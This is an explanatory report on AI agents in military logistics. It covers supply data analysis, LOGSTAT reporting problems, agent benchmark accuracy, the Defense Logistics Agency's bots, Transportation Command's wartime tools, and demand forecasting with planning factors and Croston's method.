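# AI agents in military logistics: data analysis, forecasting and human decision authority

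## Combat service support and AI agents: the background

Armed forces have begun to use AI agents in logistics to analyse supply data, forecast demand and draft supply plans. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and pursues a goal over several steps. It plans, uses software tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. These agents are entering a field that armies long called combat service support, meaning the supply, maintenance, transport, medical, personnel and finance work that keeps fighting units operating.

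Most of the armed forces involved say a human will keep the final decision, which in logistics commits stock, money or transport. So it matters both how well the agents do the work and whether a person who approves an agent's proposal is really deciding anything. Much of the public evidence is American, and a good deal of it is officials and vendors describing their own systems, which is weaker evidence than a measured result.

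### What combat service support covers

The US Army's 2003 field manual on combat service support divides the work into 11 functions in its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Army Combat Service Support*. A Federation of American Scientists page summarizes them as "man, arm, fuel, fix, and move the force". The Army has since regrouped the functions under the name "sustainment", and the last column below shows where each one fits in *ADP 4-0 Sustainment* (2019).

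| Function in 2003 | One task | Place in the 2019 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Issue an item from stock to the unit that needs it | Logistics |
| Field services | Run showers and laundries | Logistics |
| Transportation | Move cargo by road, rail, air or water | Logistics |
| Maintenance | Diagnose a fault and swap the broken part | Logistics |
| Explosive ordnance disposal | Make an unexploded shell safe | Protection, outside sustainment |
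| Health service support | Treat casualties during evacuation | Health service support |
| Human resource support | Notify the next of kin | Personnel services |
| Financial management | Find the right fund to pay for a contract | Financial management |
| Legal support | Handle claims against the Army | Personnel services |
| Religious support | Hold services of worship | Personnel services |
| Band support | Play for troops and the public | Personnel services |

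The U.S. Army changed the term in 2009, when a manual titled *Sustainment* replaced the 2003 *Combat Service Support*, according to the Army's *Army releases new sustainment manual* (2009). In the new manual's introduction, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, the Army declared the older term "no longer used as Army doctrine lexicon" and warned that the two terms do not have quite the same scope. The clearest difference is bomb disposal, which the Army moved to another branch of doctrine. The 2003 manual treated engineering as outside help, but by 2019 general engineering counted as part of logistics. Other armies, including Australia's, still use the older term, and the two are close enough to use interchangeably for the work this report covers, which is supply, transport, maintenance and their funding.

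### One part, from depot to unit

When an Army truck's alternator fails, a mechanic finds the fault, and a clerk in the unit requests a replacement through the Army's supply system. If the warehouse that serves the unit has one in stock, the soldiers there issue it, which completes the request.

If the shelf is empty, the request goes up to the national level. For most common spares that means the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys, stores and distributes goods for all the US armed services. The agency runs nine supply chains, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Months earlier, a planner there decided how many alternators to stock, and a contracting officer ordered them from a manufacturer. Now workers at a depot, such as the one at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, pick and pack one. US Transportation Command, which moves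 forces and cargo between continents, arranges space on an aircraft or a ship, often a commercial one. Port troops unload the part. Movement-control staff in the theatre of operations assign it a truck, a support battalion hauls it forward to the warehouse, and the unit's support company brings it to the mechanic.

Many people are involved in supplying one alternator, and most of them never meet. They work from records and from the regular status reports in which units state their stocks and needs. Several of them also hold decision authority, the recognised power to commit people, stock, money or transport. When two divisions want the last alternator, a named person is responsible for choosing which one gets it.

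### Contested logistics

The account of the alternator's journey leaves out enemy attack. Contested logistics is logistics that an enemy attacks or disrupts, including through cyberspace, and US law defines a contested environment broadly enough to cover strikes on facilities inside the United States. The 2003 manual already listed "survivability" among the marks of good support, and noted that the spare routes and duplicate stocks that protect supplies cost money that an efficient system would save.

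DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports that Gen. Randall Reed, the head of Transportation Command, spoke in September 2026 of moving away from predictable routes towards "randomized push logistics". In a "push" system the supplier sends goods based on its own estimate of need, whereas in a "pull" system it waits for a unit to ask. Someone therefore has to estimate demand before requests arrive, and if routes must also vary so that an enemy cannot learn them, someone has to redo the transport plan far more often. This is the practical argument for handing some of the planning to software.

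Army doctrine calls for much the same from people. The 2019 publication lists "anticipation" among its principles, meaning that staff use professional judgment and intuition to foresee a need and start to meet it before orders arrive. But Reed also called AI an "engineered vulnerability" if an enemy manages to manipulate it.

### What makes a system an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that runs a loop.

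1. The program gives the model a goal, a list of the tools it may use (a stock database, a forecasting program, an email system) and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a plan, or the next piece of one, and a request to use one of the tools.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and picks the next step, which may mean dropping the first plan.

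The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or when the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The surrounding program, not the model, accesses the database and the email system, so whoever configures the program determines what the agent can do. An agent whose tools only read data can at worst mislead its user, while one with a tool that places orders can also spend money.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025) is a report from a research centre sponsored by the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The report borrows a definition from Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, in which agentic systems keep taking actions that contribute to a goal over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". It treats being agentic as a matter of degree, based on the complexity of the goal,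 the complexity of the environment, how well the system adapts, and how far it executes on its own. Friar and Payne date the term's rise to about December 2024, and labels that become popular so quickly tend to be applied to older products too.

### "Which units will run short of fuel?"

The differences between an agent and older software are easiest to see in a single request. In an invented example, a battalion has 30,000 litres of fuel, usually burns 9,000 a day, and expects a fuel convoy in exactly three days. It has orders to make a long road move tomorrow, which will raise that day's use to 14,000 litres.

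A dashboard displays the latest reported figures, such as 30,000 litres on hand, perhaps in green. The user has to work out what they mean.

A statistical forecasting model uses past consumption to estimate daily use at about 9,000 litres, with a margin of error. It estimates only this quantity, and it accounts for the road move only if someone has included planned movements in its inputs.

A scripted bot follows steps that a person wrote beforehand. Every morning at six it copies the stock figures, divides them by the usual daily use and emails a list of units with less than three days of fuel. The battalion has 3.3 days, so it is not on the list. If a unit's report is missing, the bot skips the unit or halts, depending on its script.

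A chat assistant can explain the calculation, or do it if the user pastes in the figures. Some assistants can also look up a record. But the user directs the exchange. Unless the user thinks to ask about tomorrow's movements, the assistant will probably answer from the figures it already has.

An agent with the right tools would start with the same stock figures, but it could also query the operations schedule, find the road move, rerun the forecasting model with first-day consumption of 14,000 litres, and compare the result with the convoy timetable. After the move, 16,000 litres would remain, enough for a little under 1.8 days at the usual rate, so the battalion would run out about five hours before the convoy arrives. The agent could report this and draft a request for an earlier delivery.

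The agent checked the schedule without being told to, which is both its advantage over the bot and a danger. The bot's mistakes are at least consistent from day to day, but the same agent might on another day skip the schedule, or fill a gap in the data with a bad guess, and still write a confident report.

In practice these categories mix. The agent in the example uses a forecasting model as one of its tools, and the agent's findings may appear on a dashboard. Any of the five can serve as a decision support system, software that gathers data and presents information or options to a person who decides. The categories are best told apart by who or what picks the next step: the user, the person who wrote the script, or the model while it runs.

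### The bots at the Defense Logistics Agency

DLA is a good place to try the test because its officials have used nearly all of these words. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency's chief information officer (CIO) announced in September 2026 that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously there. If they all fit the definition above, this would be one of the larger known uses of agents in military logistics.

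The agency built its first bot in 2018. By February 2021 it was using bots in 109 processes, 86 of which needed no human interaction, according to *Pentagon’s logistics agency utilizes software bots to improve accuracy, efficiency* (Molinaro, 2021). One bot created sales orders for missing bills for leased printers and scanners, and billed more than $1.5 million in its first few months. Others blacked out sensitive passages in documents for public release. Still others collected suppliers' notes on contracts affected by COVID-19 and passed them to contracting officials, who decided what to do.

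These bots are scripted. *DLA Land and Maritime embraces Digital Business Transformation* (Han, 2024) quotes Frank Wood, who manages the programme, as saying that bots "have an IQ of zero" and do only what humans have told them to do. At DLA Land and Maritime, bots closed discrepancy reports that needed no action and sent out files of stock numbers. An analyst there was designing one to assign more than 3,000 requests for supply assistance a month to staff.

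The situation was much the same in March 2026. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes bots at another branch that route referrals, notify suppliers, fetch proof of delivery and tidy up records after a contract award, work that Skelton calls "repetitive, rule-based workflows". Employees map the process, write the bot and run it through a test plan before it goes live. Over the period for which the team won an internal award, the bots covered 20 uses, completed more than 75,000 records and saved about 18,000 hours of work, or about 14 minutes a record. That is plausible for copying data between systems, but the hours saved are the agency's own estimate, and Skelton does not explain how the team arrived at it.

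The billing bot scores high on only one of Friar and Payne's four components, the ability to execute on its own. Its goal is narrow, its environment is a known set of screens and forms, and it adapts only to what its author foresaw. The phrase "running autonomously" therefore does not distinguish the bots of 2021 from agents.

In 2020 the agency launched a digital programme, and some two years later ExecutiveGov reported that it had deployed more than 120 bots and was adding about 40 a year. At that pace, the scripted bots alone would have passed 200 around 2024, unless the agency retired a fair number of them. The figure of "nearly 200" is therefore roughly what the old programme would have produced without any AI agents.

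The Defense Logistics Agency probably does have some real AI agents. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates* reports that at an event on 1 May 2025 the agency's CIO, Adarryl Roberts, described using agentic AI to connect roughly 24 separate systems behind chatbots. He later said that AI agents were in use in customer service and IT. His example, given in GovCIO Media's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*, was that when customers call to ask where their package is, the help desk has to search 24 or 25 systems. In the agency's interview *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts said he wanted customers to be able to check or cancel orders themselves.

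These accounts don't give enough detail to tell whether such an assistant is an agent. It is one if the model chooses which system to query, reads the result and tries another system when the first returns nothing. If it only matches the question to one of a few fixed lookups, it is a chat assistant with a search function. Permission to cancel orders would matter more than either label, because cancelling an order changes what somebody receives.

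Shortly before the September announcement, officials still spoke of agents that do supply work itself as a future development. In March, Roberts referred to a "digital employee" that was yet to come. In August, the head of the agency's new transformation centre described AI agents that flag stock problems in the background as a step beyond the current plan, according to Goulait (2026) in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*. Her deputy, however, said that agentic AI had already proved useful. Simple agents are also quick to build with the tools of 2026, so a rapid build-up over the summer is possible.

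We think most of the nearly 200 are scripted bots under a newer name, and that a smaller group of customer-service and IT assistants may meet the definition. None of the bots that Molinaro, Han and Skelton describe meets it.

In February 2026 Roberts contrasted automated bots, each able to do the work of more than a dozen employees, with AI systems that people could not yet fully trust. Mahoney (2026), in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*, paraphrases him as wanting AI to be "a decision enabler, not a decision maker". Roberts has also said that the agency favours deterministic models, which, unlike language models, reliably return the same output for the same input.

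Yet DLA already buys a great deal through ordinary automation, which the US military was using for purchases well before the term "agentic" came into use. Roberts told a conference in November 2025 that the agency handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, Nextgov reported, and that the next step was to stop orders from dropping out of the automated process for a human to fix.

### Earlier attempts

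Since about 1990, military logistics researchers have worked toward some of the capabilities people now expect from AI agents, especially the ability to repair plans automatically when conditions change. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's high-risk research, paid for most of the early work.

Its best-known product is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, which US planners used in 1991 during the Gulf War to schedule the movement of forces. A plan could involve up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo, whose starting points, destinations and routes all had to fit together. DART produced in hours what had taken weeks by older methods. Human planners changed an assumption, and the tool recalculated the schedule and showed where it no longer worked. DARPA later said that this one application had repaid its 30 years of investment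 in AI, but it was judging its own programme, and the saving is hard to check. Later deployment-planning systems replaced DART.

DARPA's Advanced Logistics Project, which ran from 1996 to 2001, was closer to the present idea. Researchers gave each organisation in the supply chain its own software agent. A battalion's agent calculated what the battalion would need and passed the task of supplying it to a warehouse's agent, which could fill the order from stock or pass it on to agents for depots and trucks. If a truck broke down, the affected agents revised their parts of the plan and sent the changes along the chain. In demonstrations, the network built detailed plans for large operations and kept them up to date as events changed. The agents had no language model and ran on rules that programmers had written for each organisation, so they could replan only in ways the programmers had provided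 for.

A network of this kind is an obvious target, so the follow-on programme, UltraLog, tried to make it survive attack. DARPA wanted the system to lose no more than 20 per cent of its capability and 30 per cent of its performance over 180 days of simulated war, even with up to 45 per cent of its computing infrastructure lost. By the programme's end in the mid-2000s, the researchers were running networks of around a thousand agents. The lasting product was the underlying software, Cougaar, which DARPA released as open source. The armed services did not adopt the full system for everyday supply planning.

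The Army returned to AI in 2017, this time for data analysis. Its Logistics Support Activity, which kept the service's logistics records, had tried IBM's Watson system on maintenance data from part of the fleet of Stryker armoured vehicles. Stone (2017), in *Army logistics integrating new AI, cloud capabilities*, calls the trial a success, citing an IBM partner's statement that Watson had picked out what was important from about a billion bytes of raw data. He does not report whether more Strykers stayed in running order as a result. A $135 million contract for cloud services and software, including access to Watson, followed the trial.

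The next project's results were easier to measure. Seven Army analysts were auditing 10 per cent of all transport requests and moving goods from aircraft to cheaper transport where they could. Their commander said this saved about $100 million a year, and he wanted Watson to audit every request. Savings would have grown less than tenfold if the analysts were already choosing the most expensive shipments, but even a fraction of that increase would have covered the contract. The Logistics Support Activity has since become the Army's Logistics Data Analysis Center, and it is unclear whether Watson ever took over the audits.

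## Analysing logistics data: from unit reports to a picture of stocks

Analysis of an army's stocks relies on soldiers' counts, which the US Army records in the logistics status report, or LOGSTAT. Each unit regularly reports its stock on hand, consumption and expected needs, usually for the next 72 hours. The report covers what a unit uses up or loses, chiefly food, water, fuel, ammunition and equipment. NATO allies exchange similar reports, many of them through a shared software suite called LOGFAS.

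*The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025) traces a report's route through an armoured brigade. Platoons count what they have and tell their company, which sends a short list by radio or as a text message from a vehicle terminal. The battalion's supply officer compares the companies' figures with a forecast, calls any company whose numbers look odd, and combines the lists in a spreadsheet. The brigade staff do the same with the battalions' reports and request supplies from the division 48 to 72 hours before they are needed. They also build the commander a shared display of stocks, known as the logistics common operating picture.

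Barron, who trains support units at Fort Irwin in California, writes that in practice brigades on exercise there constantly struggle to report accurately and on time.

### Why the reports are late or wrong

The problem is old. *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight* (Downie, Roosa and colleagues, 2016) put brigades' reporting at below 48 per cent across six consecutive exercises observed at another training centre. The paper doesn't explain whether that figure reflects only missing reports or also bad ones, but either way the staff above lacked much of the information they needed. Ten years later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that logistics data could be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time they reached a corps headquarters. A battalion that burns 9,000 litres of fuel a day will have much less fuel than a day-old report shows.

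Some reports are delayed because units move, networks fail, or staff are watching a different system from the one used to send the message. Some are wrong because a platoon runs out of time to count and sends "No change".

Unclear definitions cause subtler errors. A battalion that receives three days of packed meals and hands them straight to its soldiers can report a full stock or an empty one, depending on whether "issued" means "consumed". A freshly refuelled armoured battalion has more than 24,000 gallons (about 91,000 litres) of fuel in its vehicles' tanks, but it leaves all of this out of its report if it counts only the fuel in its fuel trucks. Barron thinks the larger problem is that subordinate units often don't know what they are supposed to report.

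Many reports reduce stock levels to colours. Units have tended to report amber below 90 per cent and red at 70 per cent. If red triggers an emergency fuel delivery, a convoy goes out to deliver less than one truckload. The U.S. Army's *Assessment-based sustainment reporting* describes a familiar briefing in which a commander hears that an item has almost run out, then later learns that the report was wrong or that no upcoming mission needed the item.

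Staffs could catch many of these errors, but often they only add up the reports and pass them on. In Barron's example, each battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room to store. The division then sends four tankers and eight soldiers on a pointless trip that a few phone calls would have prevented. Workload is one reason staffs don't make these checks. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026) describes logisticians who spend so long collecting and combining figures by hand that they have little time to think about them.

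Soldiers also adjust reports to avoid scrutiny, protect their unit's size or make accounts balance, usually without malice, according to Paddock and Kilbride (2026) in *Automating Reporting for Better AI*. They argue that an AI system trained on such reports will produce recommendations that look precise but are wrong.

### Automating the count

The simplest remedy is to speed up reporting. In 2025, officers of the 101st Airborne Division presented a LOGSTAT app that combines unit reports automatically. One of them said it cut a four-hour job to 15 or 20 minutes, according to AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*. The app was still in development, and the figure is his own. The Army Software Factory, where soldiers write software, is working on a similar project, LOG TAK. An app like this reduces typing errors and delay, but it does not stop a platoon from simply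 sending "No change".

Scanning also ties the record to a physical object. The U.S. Army's *5 ways AMC is transforming how the Army sustains the fight* reports that an app called ParaLine has cut inventory time by 80 per cent in some cases, but does not give the usual saving.

Paddock and Kilbride want to remove the human reporter where possible. Soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick, but a cheap sensor could read the level continuously. Their evidence shows that this goal is far off. An Army team tried to send data directly from four M1A2 tanks to a command system. Sending a handful of fault codes required a special software upgrade, days of work on each tank and a carefully configured radio network. The AI at the other end could answer only basic questions about how often faults occurred and what they meant.

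Paddock and Kilbride, who both work at the Army's AI Integration Center, conclude that the Army needs low-cost sensors on its vehicles. The trial didn't test such sensors, and mainly showed that connecting existing equipment is slow and expensive. Sensors also break, and even with a perfect fuel gauge, staff must still decide whether fuel in a vehicle's tank counts as stock.

More frequent reporting is riskier in war, because an enemy can locate a unit by its radio signals. The U.S. Army's *Data-Centric Command and Control* proposes that units update their figures throughout the day in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining military data feeds, so that headquarters does not have to wait for a single evening report. Paddock and Kilbride would process data near the vehicles and send only the results upward, in short bursts at set times. One armoured brigade relied instead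 on its vehicle terminals and FM radios, which made its staff work more efficient, according to the U.S. Army's *Logistics Evolution at the National Training Center*.

### How an agent would work through the reports

Suppose the commander of a brigade with three battalions asks an AI agent how much fuel the brigade has. The agent is allowed to read the battalions' reports, the vehicle list, the delivery records and the operations schedule.

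1. **Find the sources.** The agent lists the files and database tables open to it and reads their column headings and dates. It finds tonight's three battalion reports, and a separate one from the company that carries fuel for the 2nd Battalion.
2. **Reconcile names and units.** The 1st Battalion reports 12,000 gallons of "JP-8". The 2nd reports "Class IIIB, 60%", and the 3rd reports 45,000 litres of "F-34". JP-8 and F-34 are the American and NATO names for the same jet fuel, which US ground vehicles also burn. Class IIIB means bulk fuel of any kind, so the agent has to assume that the 2nd Battalion means JP-8 too, and it should record the assumption. It converts the gallons to about 45,400 litres. The vehicle list gives the 2nd Battalion a capacity of 80,000 litres, so 60 per cent is 48,000.
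3. **Write and run a query.** The agent writes a short piece of code, usually in the database language SQL, to add up the latest reports. The first result is 158,400 litres. That is too high, because the fuel company's 20,000 litres are already in the 2nd Battalion's figure. An agent that checks how many reports went into the sum will find four where it expected three, remove the duplicate and get 138,400.
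4. **Flag contradictions.** The 3rd Battalion's figure is the same as yesterday's. Yet the schedule has it driving all day, and the delivery records contain no refill. The agent can't tell from the data what the true figure is, so it should put the question to the battalion's supply officer instead of filling in a guess. The same comparison might expose figures that an enemy had falsified, unless the enemy had altered the other records to match.
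5. **Summarise, with links.** The agent reports about 138,000 litres as of 18:00, warns that 45,000 of them rest on a doubtful report, and links every figure to the record it came from.

At the second step, an agent could misread the 1st Battalion's gallons as litres and get a wrong total of 105,000. A reader who follows the link to the battalion's report can see the mistake, and a second query might also reveal it.

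The correct total can also mislead. If the commander wants to refuel a neighbouring unit, and 90,000 of the 138,000 litres are already in her own vehicles' tanks, she can give away at most 48,000. Checking the links in the summary will not reveal the misunderstanding, because the records all support the total. The best protection is for the agent to state how it read the request, for example "all fuel on hand, including fuel in vehicle tanks", so that the commander, who knows what the figure is for, can object.

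### How often agents get it right

Public error rates for military data agents are hard to find. The best measurements come from civilian benchmarks, which give an agent databases and questions with known answers.

*Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) contains 632 tasks drawn from large databases that companies use, some with more than 1,000 columns. An agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent on an older test with small, tidy databases. Most of the failures on *Spider 2.0* came from choosing the wrong table or column, or from planning the calculation badly.

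*DABstep* (Egg and colleagues, 2025) is closer to staff work and uses data from the payments company Adyen. The agent has to look up definitions and rules in a manual and apply them to the data, much as a supply officer has to know what counts as "on hand". At first, the best agent answered 14.55 per cent of the hard questions correctly. By spring 2026 the leading entries were close to 90 per cent. One of them, from Nvidia, had worked through sample questions beforehand and built a library of reusable functions for that dataset. A logistics staff asks many of the same questions every day, so it could prepare an agent in the same way.

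Scores were lower on unfamiliar data spread over several systems. The Data Agent Benchmark, released in 2026 by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, has 54 questions across 12 datasets. Identifiers for the same item may be written differently in different databases, a problem that is also common in military supply data. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the team's tests, answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly in a single attempt.

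The test in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the commander's problem, because requests are often ambiguous and the agent can question a simulated user before it answers. GPT-5 completed 17 per cent of the tasks when it chose its own steps, and under 9 per cent when the conversation followed a more fixed structure. The scores also depend on handling follow-up requests and avoiding coding errors, so they don't measure misunderstanding alone, but they suggest that models of 2025 were poor at working out what a user wanted.

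The models in these tests are no longer the best available, and current ones presumably do better. Errors in the benchmarks also make the scores rough. Jin and colleagues (2026) checked samples from two of the best-known database benchmarks, one of them a version of *Spider 2.0*, and found errors in more than half of the examples. Some questions were ambiguous, and some official answers were wrong because the specialists who wrote them had made the same kinds of mistake as the agents.

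The most useful lesson from *DABstep* for a headquarters is probably that an agent can become reliable on a known dataset with agreed definitions and tested code, but a good score there is weak evidence of how it will perform in the first week of a new operation, when the units and data sources have changed.

### Transportation Command in the Iran war

The most detailed public account of AI analysing logistics data in wartime comes from US Transportation Command. The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iran's response disrupted shipping near the Strait of Hormuz, and the command had to reroute aircraft through other airfields and spread out its fuel stores.

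In April Gen. Reed, the command's head, told reporters that "smart" systems had helped his staff keep track of events and develop options faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026). He gave no measurements, but Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, provided figures in the autumn in an interview for Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026).

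The command's data scientists and engineers normally work in a separate building and receive requests by email. When the war began, the command's leaders moved them onto the operations floor, where they could see aircraft movements and attacks on the same screens as everyone else. Officers brought them problems, and Samuelson wanted a first working version of each tool within 24 hours. The team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all within the Maven Smart System. Only some were still in use in the autumn, which is normal for prototypes, so the count is a better measure of speed than of usefulness.

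One tool was for the command's political adviser, who was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables. It collected the cables and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as reports of a country's new limits on the use of its bases or airspace.

The team then applied the tool to the command's own data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning Reed could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements had been late. Samuelson said the same job used to take four or five people several hours.

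These are the command's own figures, and Samuelson gave no error rate. The comparison also somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the 15 seconds cover only the time from question to answer, after the tool has spent a day taking in data, whereas the old figure covers the whole job. Even so, the tool saves a lot of time if its summaries are accurate.

Someone on the floor may notice if the morning summary miscounts late flights, because the staff have been watching those flights all day. But if the cable tool leaves out a notice that a country has closed its airspace, nobody can tell from the summary, and the omission may surface only when a crew files a flight plan. The command could measure the accuracy of both tools with little extra work by having people do the same jobs by hand on a few randomly chosen days and comparing the results.

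Vincent does not give enough detail to tell whether either tool is an agent or a language model that runs a fixed routine. Samuelson gave much of the credit to the underlying platform, Maven, which has a layer that links rows in many databases to the real things they describe, such as a particular aircraft or airfield. People had therefore already reconciled much of the data before the new apps used it.

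### Access to data

*Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how AI decision support might speed up two military processes, one of them ammunition resupply (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). It concludes that the main obstacle is access to data, more than the software. The information such a system needs exists within the force, but much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that small units keep for themselves.

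The Pentagon has been trying to fix this for 20 years. Its 2006 defence review called for common data standards, and a January 2026 memorandum from the defence secretary ordered every part of the department to list its data and open up access. According to the CSET study, the armed forces now share intelligence and the locations of their own units almost in real time, but have made relatively little progress with ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers, or spare parts. This fits Transportation Command's quick success with data on aircraft movements and cargo flows that was already in Maven.

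The remaining barriers are mostly bureaucratic. Units worry that outsiders will misread their data or find mistakes in them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think these worries are reasonable but that data owners should help design the system instead of withholding data. Officials who work with agents describe the same problem. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* quotes Col. Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence command as saying that, at department level, "We just don't have a good grasp" of where the data are.

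The study's claim about software has weaker support. It argues that companies such as UPS and FedEx already run the kind of systems needed, although it accepts that adapting them would take significant work. The military systems it proposes don't exist yet, so nobody knows which part would be harder. The study also favours narrow, well-defined uses of AI over one large agent that does everything. The benchmark results suggest that a general-purpose agent with full access to the data would still make many mistakes.

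Paddock and Kilbride disagree with the CSET study more directly, writing that the Army has plenty of accessible logistics data but that the data's quality falls short. The two sides seem to have different data in mind. Platz and Smith (2025), in *Army Sustainment Enterprise’s Delayed Approach to Data Modernization*, point out that the Army records maintenance and spare parts in one system and one format, down to the individual vehicle. It has no such central database for fuel, water and ammunition, and two brigades may record the same thing in different ways. The Army runs more than 15 large training exercises a year, and each produces consumption figures, yet every new unit starts its estimates from scratch.

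Platz and Smith would like a common standard, but they note that software could instead convert each unit's format into a shared one. Language models are well suited to this because they can read a badly labelled spreadsheet and propose what each column means. Agents may therefore reduce the format differences that now limit their own use, provided the units share their spreadsheets and someone checks the proposed meanings.

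Adarryl Roberts of the Defense Logistics Agency told organisations in February 2026, "Don't wait for perfect," because people already make decisions with imperfect data, Mahoney reports. He has a point, because without an agent to analyse day-old fuel figures, a tired captain would realistically be working from the same figures.

But the captain may know that one battalion always rounds up, and can phone another whose report looks strange. An agent has information about the rounding only if someone has written it down. Roberts's agency is also better placed than a brigade in the field, because its stock is in warehouses where workers can check a bin, and it is moving all its data into one cloud system. Goulait reports that the agency wants employees to see every item in every warehouse on one screen. Roberts said that using AI well requires a certain level of data quality.

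His advice holds up best where mistakes have minor consequences and are soon noticed. An agent can do little harm by using patchy reports to suggest which battalions a supply officer should phone first, and the calls will improve the data. But if it sends out tankers based on those reports, it will repeat the mistake behind Barron's wasted convoy, and do so faster. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) draws a similar lesson from early trials of the Army's new command system, in which predictive tools improved planning only when unit data were timely and reliable.

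A unit can also measure the error in its data. When a fuel truck fills a battalion to capacity, the battalion's previous stock equals its capacity minus the amount pumped. If a battalion with room for 80,000 litres reported 48,000 and then took on 40,000, it had 40,000 before the refill, so its report was 8,000 too high. An agent could make this comparison after every full refill and attach each battalion's usual error to its next report.

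## Forecasting demand for fuel, ammunition and spare parts

A supply planner needs an accurate count of today's stock and an estimate of what units will use before the next delivery can reach them. Predictive logistics means using such forecasts, along with sensor data, to supply units before they ask. According to Olsen, the US Army's sustainment manual calls for this approach. The reason is partly tactical. Solis (2026) points out in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* that a unit is already running low by the time it requests supplies, and that the request can reveal what it is about to do. Solis also describes the Army's success with the method, but that account is imagined, written as if looking back from 2035.

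A forecast differs from a requirement and a target. A forecast is an estimate of what units will consume, such as 12,000 gallons of fuel tomorrow. A requirement is the amount someone decides a unit must have, perhaps 15,000 gallons in case the march takes longer or the convoy is late. A target is a result an organisation aims to achieve, such as filling 90 per cent of orders from stock. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) aimed to reach 85 per cent "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, according to *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (Swank, 2026). This target does not show how well the agency forecasts.

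If a planner adds a safety margin to the forecast without saying so, and the next office adds its own, the force pays twice to cover the same risk. Nobody can then tell from the final figure how much of it is expected demand.

### Planning factors

The simplest way to forecast military demand is to multiply. A planning factor is a standard consumption rate, such as fuel per vehicle per hour. In an invented example, a unit has 60 armoured vehicles that each burn 20 gallons an hour and run for 10 hours a day:

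60 vehicles × 20 gallons an hour × 10 hours = 12,000 gallons a day

The method needs no records from the unit, so it works on the first day of an operation. Most of the error comes from the inputs. If only 48 of the 60 vehicles move for 7 hours, they burn 6,720 gallons, but if all 60 move for 14 hours, they burn 16,800. The rate changes too, since a tank uses more fuel crossing mud than idling in a wood. After a few days the staff can replace the standard rate with a measured one, if someone has recorded how much fuel each vehicle took on and how long it ran.

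A planning factor also depends on demand following the chosen measure of activity. The US Air Force forecasts demand for many aircraft parts from flying hours, but some parts wear mainly during take-off and landing, however long the flight. In *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements*, O'Neal, Dickens and colleagues (2022) forecast demand from the number of flights instead, and this did better than the flying-hour method for some fleets. An agent that uses the wrong measure will produce a poor forecast even if its arithmetic is correct.

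### Croston's method for intermittent demand

Planning factors work well for fuel because every working vehicle burns some. Demand for spare parts is harder to forecast. David Bella, a planner at the Defense Logistics Agency, writes in *Transforming defense logistics planning* that about 80 per cent of the agency's five million items average zero demands a year (Bella, 2026). Forecasters call demand intermittent when it is zero in most periods and irregular in size in the rest.

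Ordinary averaging methods work badly for parts that are ordered only intermittently. Exponential smoothing, one of the most common, moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest month's figure. The forecast for an intermittent part therefore jumps just after a unit orders one, then falls during the months without orders. Stock managers tend to reorder just after issuing a part, when the forecast is at its highest, so they buy too many.

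In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed estimating the size of a demand separately from the interval between demands. Both estimates change only in months with demand. The smoothing constant, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each estimate moves towards the newest figure.

- New size = old size + α × (latest demand − old size)
- New interval = old interval + α × (months since the previous demand − old interval)
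- Forecast per month = size ÷ interval

Suppose a warehouse issues the following monthly quantities of one type of truck alternator over ten months: 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 3. The starting values come from the first demand, which is 4 in the third month, and α is 0.2.

| Month | Demand | Months since previous demand | Size | Interval | Forecast per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | (start) | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
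| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 1.09 |

Nobody will order 1.09 alternators. The figure is an average rate, for working out how many the warehouse will need over a longer stretch.

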